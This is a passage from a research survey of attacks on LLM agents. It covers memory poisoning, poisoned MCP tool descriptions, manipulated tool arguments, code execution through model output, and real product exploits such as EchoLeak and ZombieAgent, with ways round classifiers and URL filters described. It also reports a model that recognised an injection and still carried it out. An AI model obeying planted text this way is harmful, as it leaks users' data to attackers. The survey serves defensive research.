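The planted text arrives in the same way as an indirect prompt injection, but the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested against it missed many of the attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a model with 70 billion parameters as a guard. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of the attacks that used commands or heavy repetition, but 42.50% of attacks, such as false facts, that lack these visible signs. DataFilter caught 23% of the attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless texts.

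Adapting the filters to memory attacks did not help much. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38.33% to 47.67%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 61.60%.

The false claim that Ana has a new address contains no instruction, and a true notice would read exactly the same. A filter could not tell the two apart from the text alone. It would need information about Ana or the sender.

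### How realistic is the attack?

Zhang and colleagues set memory poisoning aside as unrealistic and also argued that it needs privileged access to the application's memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) answered with MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary requests, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. It works on agents that save each request with the reasoning that followed and later retrieve similar records as examples to imitate.

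Suppose a team shares the meeting assistant, and a colleague wants it to answer questions about Ana's calendar using Anna's. He asks an ordinary question about Ana and adds a remark that her entries are now under Anna's name. The agent repeats the remark as the first step of its reasoning, and the software saves a record of the exchange. He asks again, shortening the remark each time, until he can leave it out because the agent copies the false step from its saved examples. The last record contains an innocent question and reasoning that substitutes Anna for Ana. When someone else asks about Ana, the software is likely to retrieve that record as an example.

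Dong and colleagues tested this on a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the false reasoning, as did 76.8% of later requests about the victim. The second rate, attack success, ranged from 57.0% when the attacker swapped patients in one hospital database to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. It exceeded 70% in only three of the six configurations, though later writers often summarise the results as over 95% injection and over 70% attack success.

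In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) called these conditions "idealized". They repeated the patient swap on an agent with an empty memory and on one with six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B.

The criticism is right about the earlier tests. Dong and colleagues mixed their attack requests with ordinary ones, but none of the ordinary requests mentioned the victim, so the agent had no genuine records about that person to retrieve instead of the attacker's. On one dataset, raising the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 still cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. On the other two datasets, the rate stayed above 80%.

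But Sunil and colleagues also sent only two attack requests for one pair of patients, whereas Dong and colleagues sent 15 for each pair, each in several versions. Sunil and colleagues also retrieved records by edit distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This favours records that contain only the victim's number over those that also name the other patient. When they sent four attack requests and retrieved ten records instead of three, the success rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and about 27% for Llama.

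So 6.67% is no better a general estimate than 76.8%. Neither study tested a memory with thousands of records against an attacker who keeps trying. The results do suggest that genuine records protect the people and subjects they cover, so a new patient or a first-time supplier would not have that protection.

The attack also depends on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues consider this common, and point out that if memory isn't shared, an attacker could take over a user's account instead. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory from their study because it is a stronger assumption than they need. An outside attacker can reach a private memory through a web page or an email.

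### Memories that rewrite what they store

Many of these experiments are also unrealistic because they save text more or less as it arrives, while many current memory systems have a model extract facts and reword them. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, each holding 2,000 harmless entries. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the planted claim, as a range across a personal, a medical and a financial agent. AgentPoison is the trigger-word attack from the previous section, which Wang and colleagues adapted to work without direct access to the store.

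| Memory | MINJA | AgentPoison | Wang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 6 to 45 | 43 to 72 | 92 to 99 |
| A-Mem | 11 to 26 | 6 to 31 | 89 to 90 |
| LangMem | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 77 to 83 |
| Mem0 | 3 to 14 | 0 to 2 | 91 to 95 |

The older attacks nearly always failed on LangMem and Mem0. The model that extracts memories dropped the unusual trigger words as noise, reworded them, or stored them separately from the false claim. It broke up MINJA's chains of reasoning in a similar way. But MINJA did poorly in these tests even when the memory stored text unchanged, so rewriting doesn't explain all of the difference from Dong and colleagues' results.

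Wang and colleagues designed their attack to survive this processing. An automated search finds a short trigger that looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names exactly. As in AgentPoison, the search also favours triggers that make the planted entry easy to retrieve. A linking sentence makes the trigger and the false claim depend on each other, so that the memory system keeps them in one entry. The attack on Mem0 never succeeded without this sentence, but with it the success rate was between 82% and 95% on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

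As with AgentPoison, these rates apply only when the trigger is in the victim's session. An attacker might place the trigger on a page that the agent later reads.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, avoid this requirement. Their attack, GhostWriter, arrives by email and waits for a request that the user was likely to make anyway. In their main example, a message claims that a colleague's address has changed, much like the false address for Ana. The attacker can't see the user's requests, but can estimate them from a public collection of business emails sorted by topic. The attacker then words the message p to be as similar as possible to a set T of likely requests:

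Score(p) = (1/|T|) Σ cos(E(p), E(qᵢ)), summed over the requests qᵢ in T

where E converts a text into a vector.

Across five agents and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it affected a later task about 60% of the time. The storage rate depends heavily on the kind of agent. Torres and colleagues assume an assistant that processes every incoming email and writes the interaction to memory, so the attacker hardly has to persuade it to save anything. OpenClaw, which saves more selectively, stored planted facts in only 8.33% of MPBench cases.

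### One planted text in five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems on the same tasks in *MemoryDojo*. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with each task in a fresh session. The attacker planted an instruction once, at the end of a tool result in the first session, and did nothing more. The table shows results, in per cent, for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The study measured retrieval and action separately.

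| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 | 45.70 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 | 24.73 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 | 16.67 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 | 14.52 |
| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 | 38.71 |

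The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent followed the retrieved text. For A-MEM, this is 0.8984 × 0.2339 = 0.210. Four of the systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, so most of the difference between them comes from retrieval. Graphiti, for example, stores whole episodes but returns only short facts about how things are related, and in one banking run those facts did not include the planted instruction.

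If each later task in Letta had an independent 15.30% chance of being affected, the attack would affect about 72% of sequences of average length at least once. It actually affected 16.67%, as the last column shows, so an entry in Letta seems to affect either most of a user's later tasks or none of them.

The researchers then had another model revise the planted text over repeated trial runs with each memory system. This raised the share of later tasks the text affected to 46.26% for Letta and 44.01% for A-MEM, but only to 9.31% for Graphiti. The text tuned on GPT-5.6-Luna also worked on three other models.

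A long history of harmless use weakened the attack. When the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations and the tasks came from all four kinds of work, the attack affected between 0% and 5.32% of later tasks. This supports Sunil and colleagues' view that a full memory offers some protection. But Yang and colleagues found at least one affected task in 45.16% of Memora's sequences, because a low rate per task adds up over a long sequence.

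### Effects that appear later

A malicious memory entry may do nothing for several sessions, so a test that ends before it acts will miss it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that covered 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory. They studied four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could pass evaluations that judged each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Because the attacks were simulated, the results show that delayed effects are possible but don't measure how common they are in practice.

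*MemoryDojo*'s results support the same conclusion. Tuning the text lowered the share of runs in which the Mem0 agent obeyed immediately from 20.97% to 9.68%, but raised the share of later tasks affected from 7.90% to 21.02%. Someone who watched only the first session would have concluded the tuned attack was weaker. In the longer mixed sequences, the effect faded over time on four of the five systems, but on Letta it stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 sessions.

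An agent that follows a planted entry may save a record of what it did, and that record then contains the attacker's instruction too. With the tuned text, 63% of A-MEM's retrievals of planted content included at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

### What defences cost

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) criticises the literature for reporting almost nothing but attack success rates. These rates don't show how useful a memory remains after an attack, or how much a defence reduces its usefulness when there is no attack. For example, an agent that saves nothing is immune to memory poisoning but can't remember what its user wants it to.

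Sunil and colleagues tested a check that gave each proposed memory entry a trust score from 0 to 1 before it was saved, based partly on a model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the check rejected all 23 entries, including harmless ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of which were attacks. All 82 had a perfect score, so changing the threshold could not have separated the attacks from the harmless entries. The check also compared the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, which an operator wouldn't normally have.

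Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen incoming requests for risks. On one hospital database, it caught 123 of 135 attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 ordinary requests. With a more specific instruction, it caught 131 of those attacks but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent.

A narrower saving policy may be a better start. Dash and colleagues recommend stating exactly what an agent may store, and OpenClaw's lower write rates fit that advice. The policy might let the meeting assistant save the user's preferences but not contact details taken from mail. The assistant would then have to ask for Ana's address or look it up in a directory each time.

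Torres and colleagues combine a policy for saving memories, which has three levels of strictness, with an optional screen that reviews each memory when the agent retrieves it. They report that this greatly reduces GhostWriter's success while making the agent only slightly less useful. Screening at retrieval can also take into account the user's current request, which isn't yet known when the memory is saved.

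**Records of origin.** Dash and colleagues also want each entry to carry a record of its source, so that software can give less weight to entries from strangers or quarantine them. That record is hard to keep accurate, because compaction mixes several sources into one summary, and the later copies in *MemoryDojo* come from the agent's own activity. A cautious rule would give every new entry the trust level of the least trusted text in the session that produced it. But almost everything a mail assistant learned would then count as untrusted, including the note from step 8 about Friday's meeting.

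If the planted entry in the invented example expired after three sessions, the chance of harm would fall from 45% to 24%. But the user's genuine preferences would also expire, as would the older genuine records that protected the patients in Sunil and colleagues' experiment. A stranger can also send the mail again after the entry expires, and Dong and colleagues note that an attacker who can use the agent at any time can act just before the victim does.

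**User confirmation.** The security company Forcepoint proposes asking the user when a new memory contradicts an old one, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Its scheme also stores each memory's source and a risk score, which rises for unfamiliar contacts and for phrases meant to shape future behaviour. The scheme gives extra weight to payment instructions and security contacts. Checking for contradictions would catch a changed address for Ana if the assistant already had the correct one. If the false address was stored first, it would contradict nothing, so only the risk score could flag it.

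Confirmation also has to come from the right person and refer to the right thing. Dong and colleagues' shopping agent saved only the runs that its user had approved, but in their attack that user was the attacker. The conditional commands in MPBench turned the user's routine "yes" into permission to save, and were among the attacks most often written to memory on both systems. A separate dialogue that shows the exact entry and its source would prevent that trick, but it would interrupt the user whenever the agent learns something.

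Checking memory entries one at a time, even carefully, would miss some newer attacks. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack built from saved experiences that are each harmless when evaluated separately, and *MemIncept* uses a set of ordinary-looking requests that together bias the agent. *DriftGuard* (2026) therefore proposes to estimate how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour. This moves the check from when memories are written to when they are used, when the entries are in the context together.

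## How can the step from plan to tool call be abused?

At step 7 of the meeting example, the assistant has decided to tell Ana about the new time. To send the email, the model has to choose a tool and fill in the recipient and text, and then ordinary software has to execute the call. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, by getting the model to choose the attacker's tool, pass a harmful argument to a legitimate tool, or write an argument that the receiving software runs as code.

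### How the model learns which tools it has

All of a model's information about its tools comes from text in its context. Most of that text now arrives through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to save developers from writing a separate connection for every tool. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, such as a calendar. When the assistant connects, the server sends each tool's name, a description of what it does, and a schema listing its arguments. The orchestrator copies all this into the context and later passes the model's calls to the server.

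Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that a tool's description is free text of any length, and that the protocol has no field for how far a client should trust it. The descriptions from all connected servers also share one context. A server that offers only weather forecasts can therefore put a sentence next to the mail tool's description, and the model reads that sentence during every task, even if nobody asks about the weather.

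In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs used hidden instructions in a tool description to make the Claude Desktop assistant and the code editor Cursor leak data, as Shaikh and Montaruli recount. Invariant called this tool poisoning. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), Invariant also used the term for "rug pulls", in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it, and "tool shadowing", in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another.

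### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on a larger scale, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Language models wrote the poisoned tools that were added to these servers. An attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to do the harm, so the poisoned tool never had to run. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

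Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself, which might also serve the attacker.

Instructions that work in a tool result mostly fail in a tool description. A tool result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that the model read at the start. Wang, Gao and colleagues therefore gave each poisoned description a condition for when to act and a plausible reason for doing so. On the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, their descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for InjecAgent's instructions when moved into tool descriptions.

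They also concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack, because they follow instructions better. Switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 23.7% to 58.5% on the 32-billion one. Size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion model was safer than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was safer than the 32-billion one.

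The benchmark recorded the calls that models wrote but didn't execute them, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Making a tool attractive

An attacker who wants the model to call a particular tool may not need to plant an instruction. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, searched for names, descriptions and argument lists that models simply prefer. A language model writes a batch of candidate tools, and the researchers measure p, the share of sample requests for which an agent picks each candidate over the normal tools. They score each candidate by

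V = p + λ(p − p₀)

where p₀ is the result for the earlier version it came from, and λ sets how much an improvement counts. The best candidates become the starting point for the next batch.

The researchers tested the resulting tools on ReAct agents in ten simulated lines of work, such as finance and IT operations. The figures are the percentages of trials in which the agent called the malicious tool.

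| Model | Attacker knows the line of work | Attacker doesn't know it | Known, with tools connected through MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 94.8 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5 | 39.0 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 23.1 | 81.1 |

Each agent also held a made-up user's personal details, which its system prompt marked as confidential. The malicious tool listed such details among its arguments, and the agents filled them in almost every time they called it. The three open models still finished at least 97% of their tasks when the attacker knew the line of work, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

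Rewriting the user's request to remove injected text changed these rates by about five points at most, which is unsurprising because the request contained nothing malicious. Warning the model about suspicious tools in the system prompt lowered them by less than seven points when the attacker knew the line of work, and by 6 to 22 points otherwise. A model can hardly identify such a tool from its description alone. Mo and colleagues found that models tended to choose tools described with words such as "comprehensive", but honest developers use those words too.

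Some agents have access to thousands of tools, too many to describe in one context. These agents first retrieve a few tool descriptions that resemble the request, and the model then chooses among them. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built ToolHijacker to attack this process. Following PoisonedRAG, they wrote each malicious tool description in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to get it chosen. They prepared the text on stand-in models, without access to the target's tools, retriever or model.

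With one planted description, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96.43% of requests in a library of 199 tools, and for 85.14% in a library of 9,650. In a test on a single task, a description with only the part meant to get it retrieved was always retrieved but chosen 5% of the time. With only the part meant to get it chosen, it was retrieved 65% of the time and chosen 63% of the time. With both parts, it was chosen 99% of the time. A simple instruction to pick the tool succeeded in only 4.14% of requests in the smaller library, partly because it didn't resemble the requests and so was seldom retrieved.

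Later models seem to resist persuasive wording somewhat better. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested eight attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on a newer group made up of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of the attacks relied on how a description framed the tool, and their average success rates were equal or lower against the newer group, falling in one case from 35% to 17%. Two others needed only the malicious tool to be present, and they still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

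### The measurement of July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the newest and broadest test. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and direct use of OpenAI's API). Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. Unlike *MCPTox*, the test let agents execute their calls, and a separate web server logged any request that reached the attacker's address.

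The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the runs with a clear outcome (2,113 of 9,215). The table lists success rates for 13 of the models.

| Model | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 |
| GLM-5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8 |
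| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7 |

According to the logs, the secret itself reached the attacker's address in only 255 runs, less than 3% of the total. This figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 other successful runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server with the attacker's address as an argument. That server only recorded the call, but a real attacker's server would have kept whatever the agent sent.

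Anthropic's newest models did best, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor, so these results don't show that more capable models are generally easier or harder to poison. The researchers think the most likely explanation for the differences is how much developers invested in safety training. They also note that some models may have seen similar attacks in training, since the scenarios come from published techniques.

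A low rate can also mean that an agent used its tools less, rather than that it resisted the attack. DeepSeek-R1 followed the poisoned text in 70.9% of cases in *MCPTox* but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment. They didn't measure how often agents completed the task without an attack, so R1 may have used its tools less, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did in Rashidi's experiment. Some agents also recognised the attack but still followed it, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failures, when it called the text a prompt injection and then carried it out.

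The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the three exceptions came from features not designed as defences against poisoning. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because 14 scenarios relied on two tools having the same name, which it doesn't allow. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call. In smolagents, where the agent acts by writing Python code and receives its tools as pieces of code, the rate was 34.4%. Five frameworks, including smolagents, may be slightly safer than their figures suggest, because the researchers' own code resolved name clashes in favour of the malicious tool.

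### The right tool with the wrong recipient

Suppose that at step 7 the assistant writes a call to the mail tool with the correct subject and time but a stranger's address as the recipient. The stranger learns about the meeting and Ana doesn't, but the final answer still tells the user that Ana knows. A contract sent in the same mail would also reach the stranger.

A list of allowed tools wouldn't catch this. Let t be the tool the task needs and a the right arguments, and let t′ and a′ be what the model writes. *MindGuard* (2025) distinguishes attacks in which t′ ≠ t from those in which t′ = t but a′ ≠ a. A list L of allowed tools checks only whether

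t′ ∈ L

The assistant needs the mail tool to do its job, so the tool has to be on the list, and the call passes the check regardless of a′.

The wrong address could have come from a stranger's mail, a false note in memory, or the description of an unrelated tool. *MCPTox* gives an example of a poisoned description with a rule that all outgoing mail must go to a different recipient. Attacks that changed an argument in this way succeeded in 46.7% of valid outputs. The rate was 36.7% when a request for the poisoned tool's supposed function was meant to trigger an unrelated call, and 26.7% when the trigger was some other action, such as creating a file. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to notice because the call still matches what the user asked for.

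Shaikh and Montaruli also found the highest rate for attacks on arguments, at 51.9%. That figure comes from 208 runs, about as many as one scenario would produce across all their models and frameworks, so it may reflect one effective text more than the type of attack. The *MCPTox* result is better evidence because it covers hundreds of different cases.

Arguments other than the recipient can be risky too, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several that security engineers know from older software. A file path can lead out of the folder that a tool is supposed to work in. A web address can point to a machine inside the company's network, which an outsider can't reach but the agent can. A search query may return every customer's records instead of one customer's.

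### When software runs what the model writes

A command shell, a Python interpreter or a database executes the input it receives, whereas a mail tool treats its arguments as data. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website where users describe maths problems in words, a model writes code to solve them, and the site runs the code. If a user words the "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt the site's database or return its contents, the site will run that code as well. Security engineers call this remote code execution, because it lets someone without access to the machine run programs on it.

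*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the flaw in widely used software. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, scans source code for places where model output can reach an interpreter. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, it found 19 such flaws in 11 frameworks, the researchers exploited real applications, and several developers then issued fixes.

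*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives smaller numbers, apparently from an earlier stage of the same work. It reports 12 remote-code-execution flaws and one file-access flaw in six frameworks. Of 51 applications tested, 16 allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. A third of the sample is a large share, but the sample may not be typical of such applications.

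*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* covers the database version of this attack. Parameterised queries, the remedy for ordinary SQL injection, still work if the developer writes the command and the model supplies only a value, such as a date. But many assistants let the model write the whole query so that users can ask questions the developer didn't foresee. If the meeting assistant looks up past meetings this way, planted text could lead the model to write a query for everyone's meetings. That query would be valid SQL, with no separate value for the software to isolate. The database has to provide the protection, for example through a read-only account limited to the user's own entries.

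Models have written harmful commands when a tool description contained instructions to do so. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and earlier on 32 poisoning cases. Success rates ranged from 15% (Qwen3 32B) to 98% for attacks aimed at running a command, and from 70% to 100% for those aimed at injecting code. The agents still carried out the user's own request in at least 96% of these runs.

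The software around the model can have similar flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 known vulnerabilities in programs that use language models and their supporting software. It cites a 2025 flaw in the code that vLLM, a program for running models, uses to read the model's tool calls. An attack could therefore work before any tool received its arguments. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a version of the MCP client mcp-remote that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine.

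Current frameworks handle these risks differently. Shaikh and Montaruli write that smolagents runs the agent's code in an isolated environment, Agno asks the user to confirm a call, and Pydantic AI checks that arguments have the right types. They also reported to LangChain that one of its functions doesn't check arguments against the schema for any MCP tool. LangChain closed the report, replying that the function was working as intended. Their audit focused on descriptions, so it doesn't show how many of today's frameworks still run model output unsafely.

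### Checking descriptions

None of the frameworks in the audit inspected descriptions or detected when one changed. The simplest remedy is pinning, in which the software stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description when the user approves it and raises an alarm if a later version doesn't match. Pinning catches rug pulls with little overhead, but it doesn't catch a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. It also misses cases where a server changes what its tool does without changing the description. According to *MalTool* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the names and descriptions of malicious tools and have hardly examined their code.

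Someone therefore has to review the description before pinning it. Shaikh and Montaruli built an automatic scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but also flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from legitimate servers. The attacks it missed came through another channel, such as a tool result, or disguised the instruction, such as by presenting it as company policy or writing it in another language. Instructions written in Chinese or German and framed as compliance rules succeeded in 66.0% of runs.

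Better patterns may not help much, because honest descriptions can resemble malicious ones. Six of the nine descriptions that caused false alarms named another tool on the same server, typically to recommend it for a related job. Honest documentation often names other tools, and so does tool shadowing. A scanner that looks for commands would also find little in Mo and colleagues' descriptions, which contain none.

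Developers disagree about who should do the review. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said the application should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass descriptions on exactly as it receives them. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation tells developers to treat servers as trusted.

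Microsoft's reply has some force when the server runs on the user's computer, as in the experiment. Installing such a server means running a stranger's program, which could often read the user's files without manipulating any model. The reply is weaker for a remote server, or a local one in a sandbox. Such a server can't itself open the user's files or send mail from the user's account, but its description can get the agent to do both with other tools.

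### Checking the call

Checks on the tool call itself apply wherever the malicious text came from. The most basic check is on argument types. The schema might require a date, a number or an email address, and software rejects anything else. This blocks a shell command in a date field, but it lets through a stranger's email address because the format is valid. A narrower type that accepted only entries from the user's contacts would stop the model from entering a new address, though it would also stop it from answering a new client's first email.

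Software outside the model can also check a value against information it already has. At step 7, it could look up who is invited to the meeting and reject any other recipient. A file tool can resolve a path and reject it if it leads outside the tool's folder. Planted text can't change how these rules are applied, because no model interprets them. However, someone has to write a rule for each tool, and the rule needs a reliable record to compare against. If the assistant had already saved the stranger's address as Ana's, a check against the saved contacts would approve it. A rule about the recipient also doesn't cover what the mail contains. Controlling the contents requires restrictions on where data may flow.

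When no rule can decide whether to allow a call, the software can ask the user. A confirmation box shows the call but not the text that led to it, as Shaikh and Montaruli observe about Agno. The user would see an email to Ana about Friday at 10:30 and have to notice that the address was wrong. That is easier if the box marks the address as new, and harder if the user has already approved 20 emails that day.

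A sandbox works after all these checks, by limiting what running code can reach. If the maths website ran its generated code in a container with no network access and no database password, the malicious "problem" would do little damage. The container has to be strict, though, because code that can read private files and open a network connection can send the files away without escaping. Many tools also exist to affect something outside the sandbox. Running the meeting assistant's code in a sandbox would not stop the mail at step 7, because the mail tool has to be able to send mail.

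## Have these attacks worked on products in use?

Most of the agents in the experiments so far were test versions that researchers built themselves. Researchers have also attacked widely used products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code, and made them leak data or save false memories.

How much a case proves depends on whether it is a demonstration, a confirmed vulnerability or criminal use. In a demonstration, a researcher gets an attack to work in accounts set up for the purpose. A vulnerability is confirmed once the vendor accepts that it is real or changes the product because of it. Criminal use means someone has used the attack on real victims for gain.

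| Case | Where the attack came in | What carried the effect | What the victim had to do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | An image in Copilot's answer | Ask Copilot a question | Confirmed |
| SpAIware, ChatGPT | A web page or document | Saved memories, then images | Have ChatGPT read the page | Confirmed |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | An email or shared file | Web requests and saved memories | Ask about mail, or share the file | Confirmed |
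| False memories, Gemini | A document | Saved memories | Ask for a summary and reply to it | Demonstration |
| GitHub's MCP server | A public bug report | Tools that read and change code | Ask about bug reports and allow the tool calls | Demonstration |
| MemoryTrap, Claude Code | A software package | Memory files and settings | Approve the installation | Confirmed |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | Built-in tasks for mail and documents | Install the extension and, by default, approve the task | Disputed |

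Security researchers found all seven, and none came to light because a criminal had used it.

### EchoLeak, a leak without a tool call

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how.

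The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft uses to catch planted instructions. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let them through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email, but the attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask. So the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common subjects, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section.

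When an employee asked about one of these subjects, the instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image. Copilot couldn't send mail on its own, but it could include an image in its answer. The browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had two safeguards against this kind of leak. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The web page loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other pages on request, and that service passed the data on. A check on tool calls would not have caught the leak, because the data left when the answer was displayed, without a tool call.

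Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to ask a question that brings up the email. Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*) and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. It made the fix on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

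Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. However, the theft was a controlled test. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Other accounts say only that Microsoft knew of no exploitation, which does not rule out unnoticed attacks.

### How attacks on ChatGPT returned after fixes

In 2024 Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, combined a similar image trick with ChatGPT's long-term memory. He describes the attack in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A user had ChatGPT read a web page, and text on the page made the model save an instruction to memory. In every later chat, that instruction made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server by requesting an invisible image.

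Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on web addresses, but only to the web version, and the later macOS app lacked it. In May 2024 he reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He demonstrated the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September. The fix stopped the app from sending data through images, but according to Rehberger, a web page could still write to memory.

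ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, sent data out by a different route. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and open a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's own servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or the employer's network could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

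OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses, to stop it from adding stolen data to them. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes how its researchers got around this rule by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these addresses unaltered, in the order that spelled out the data.

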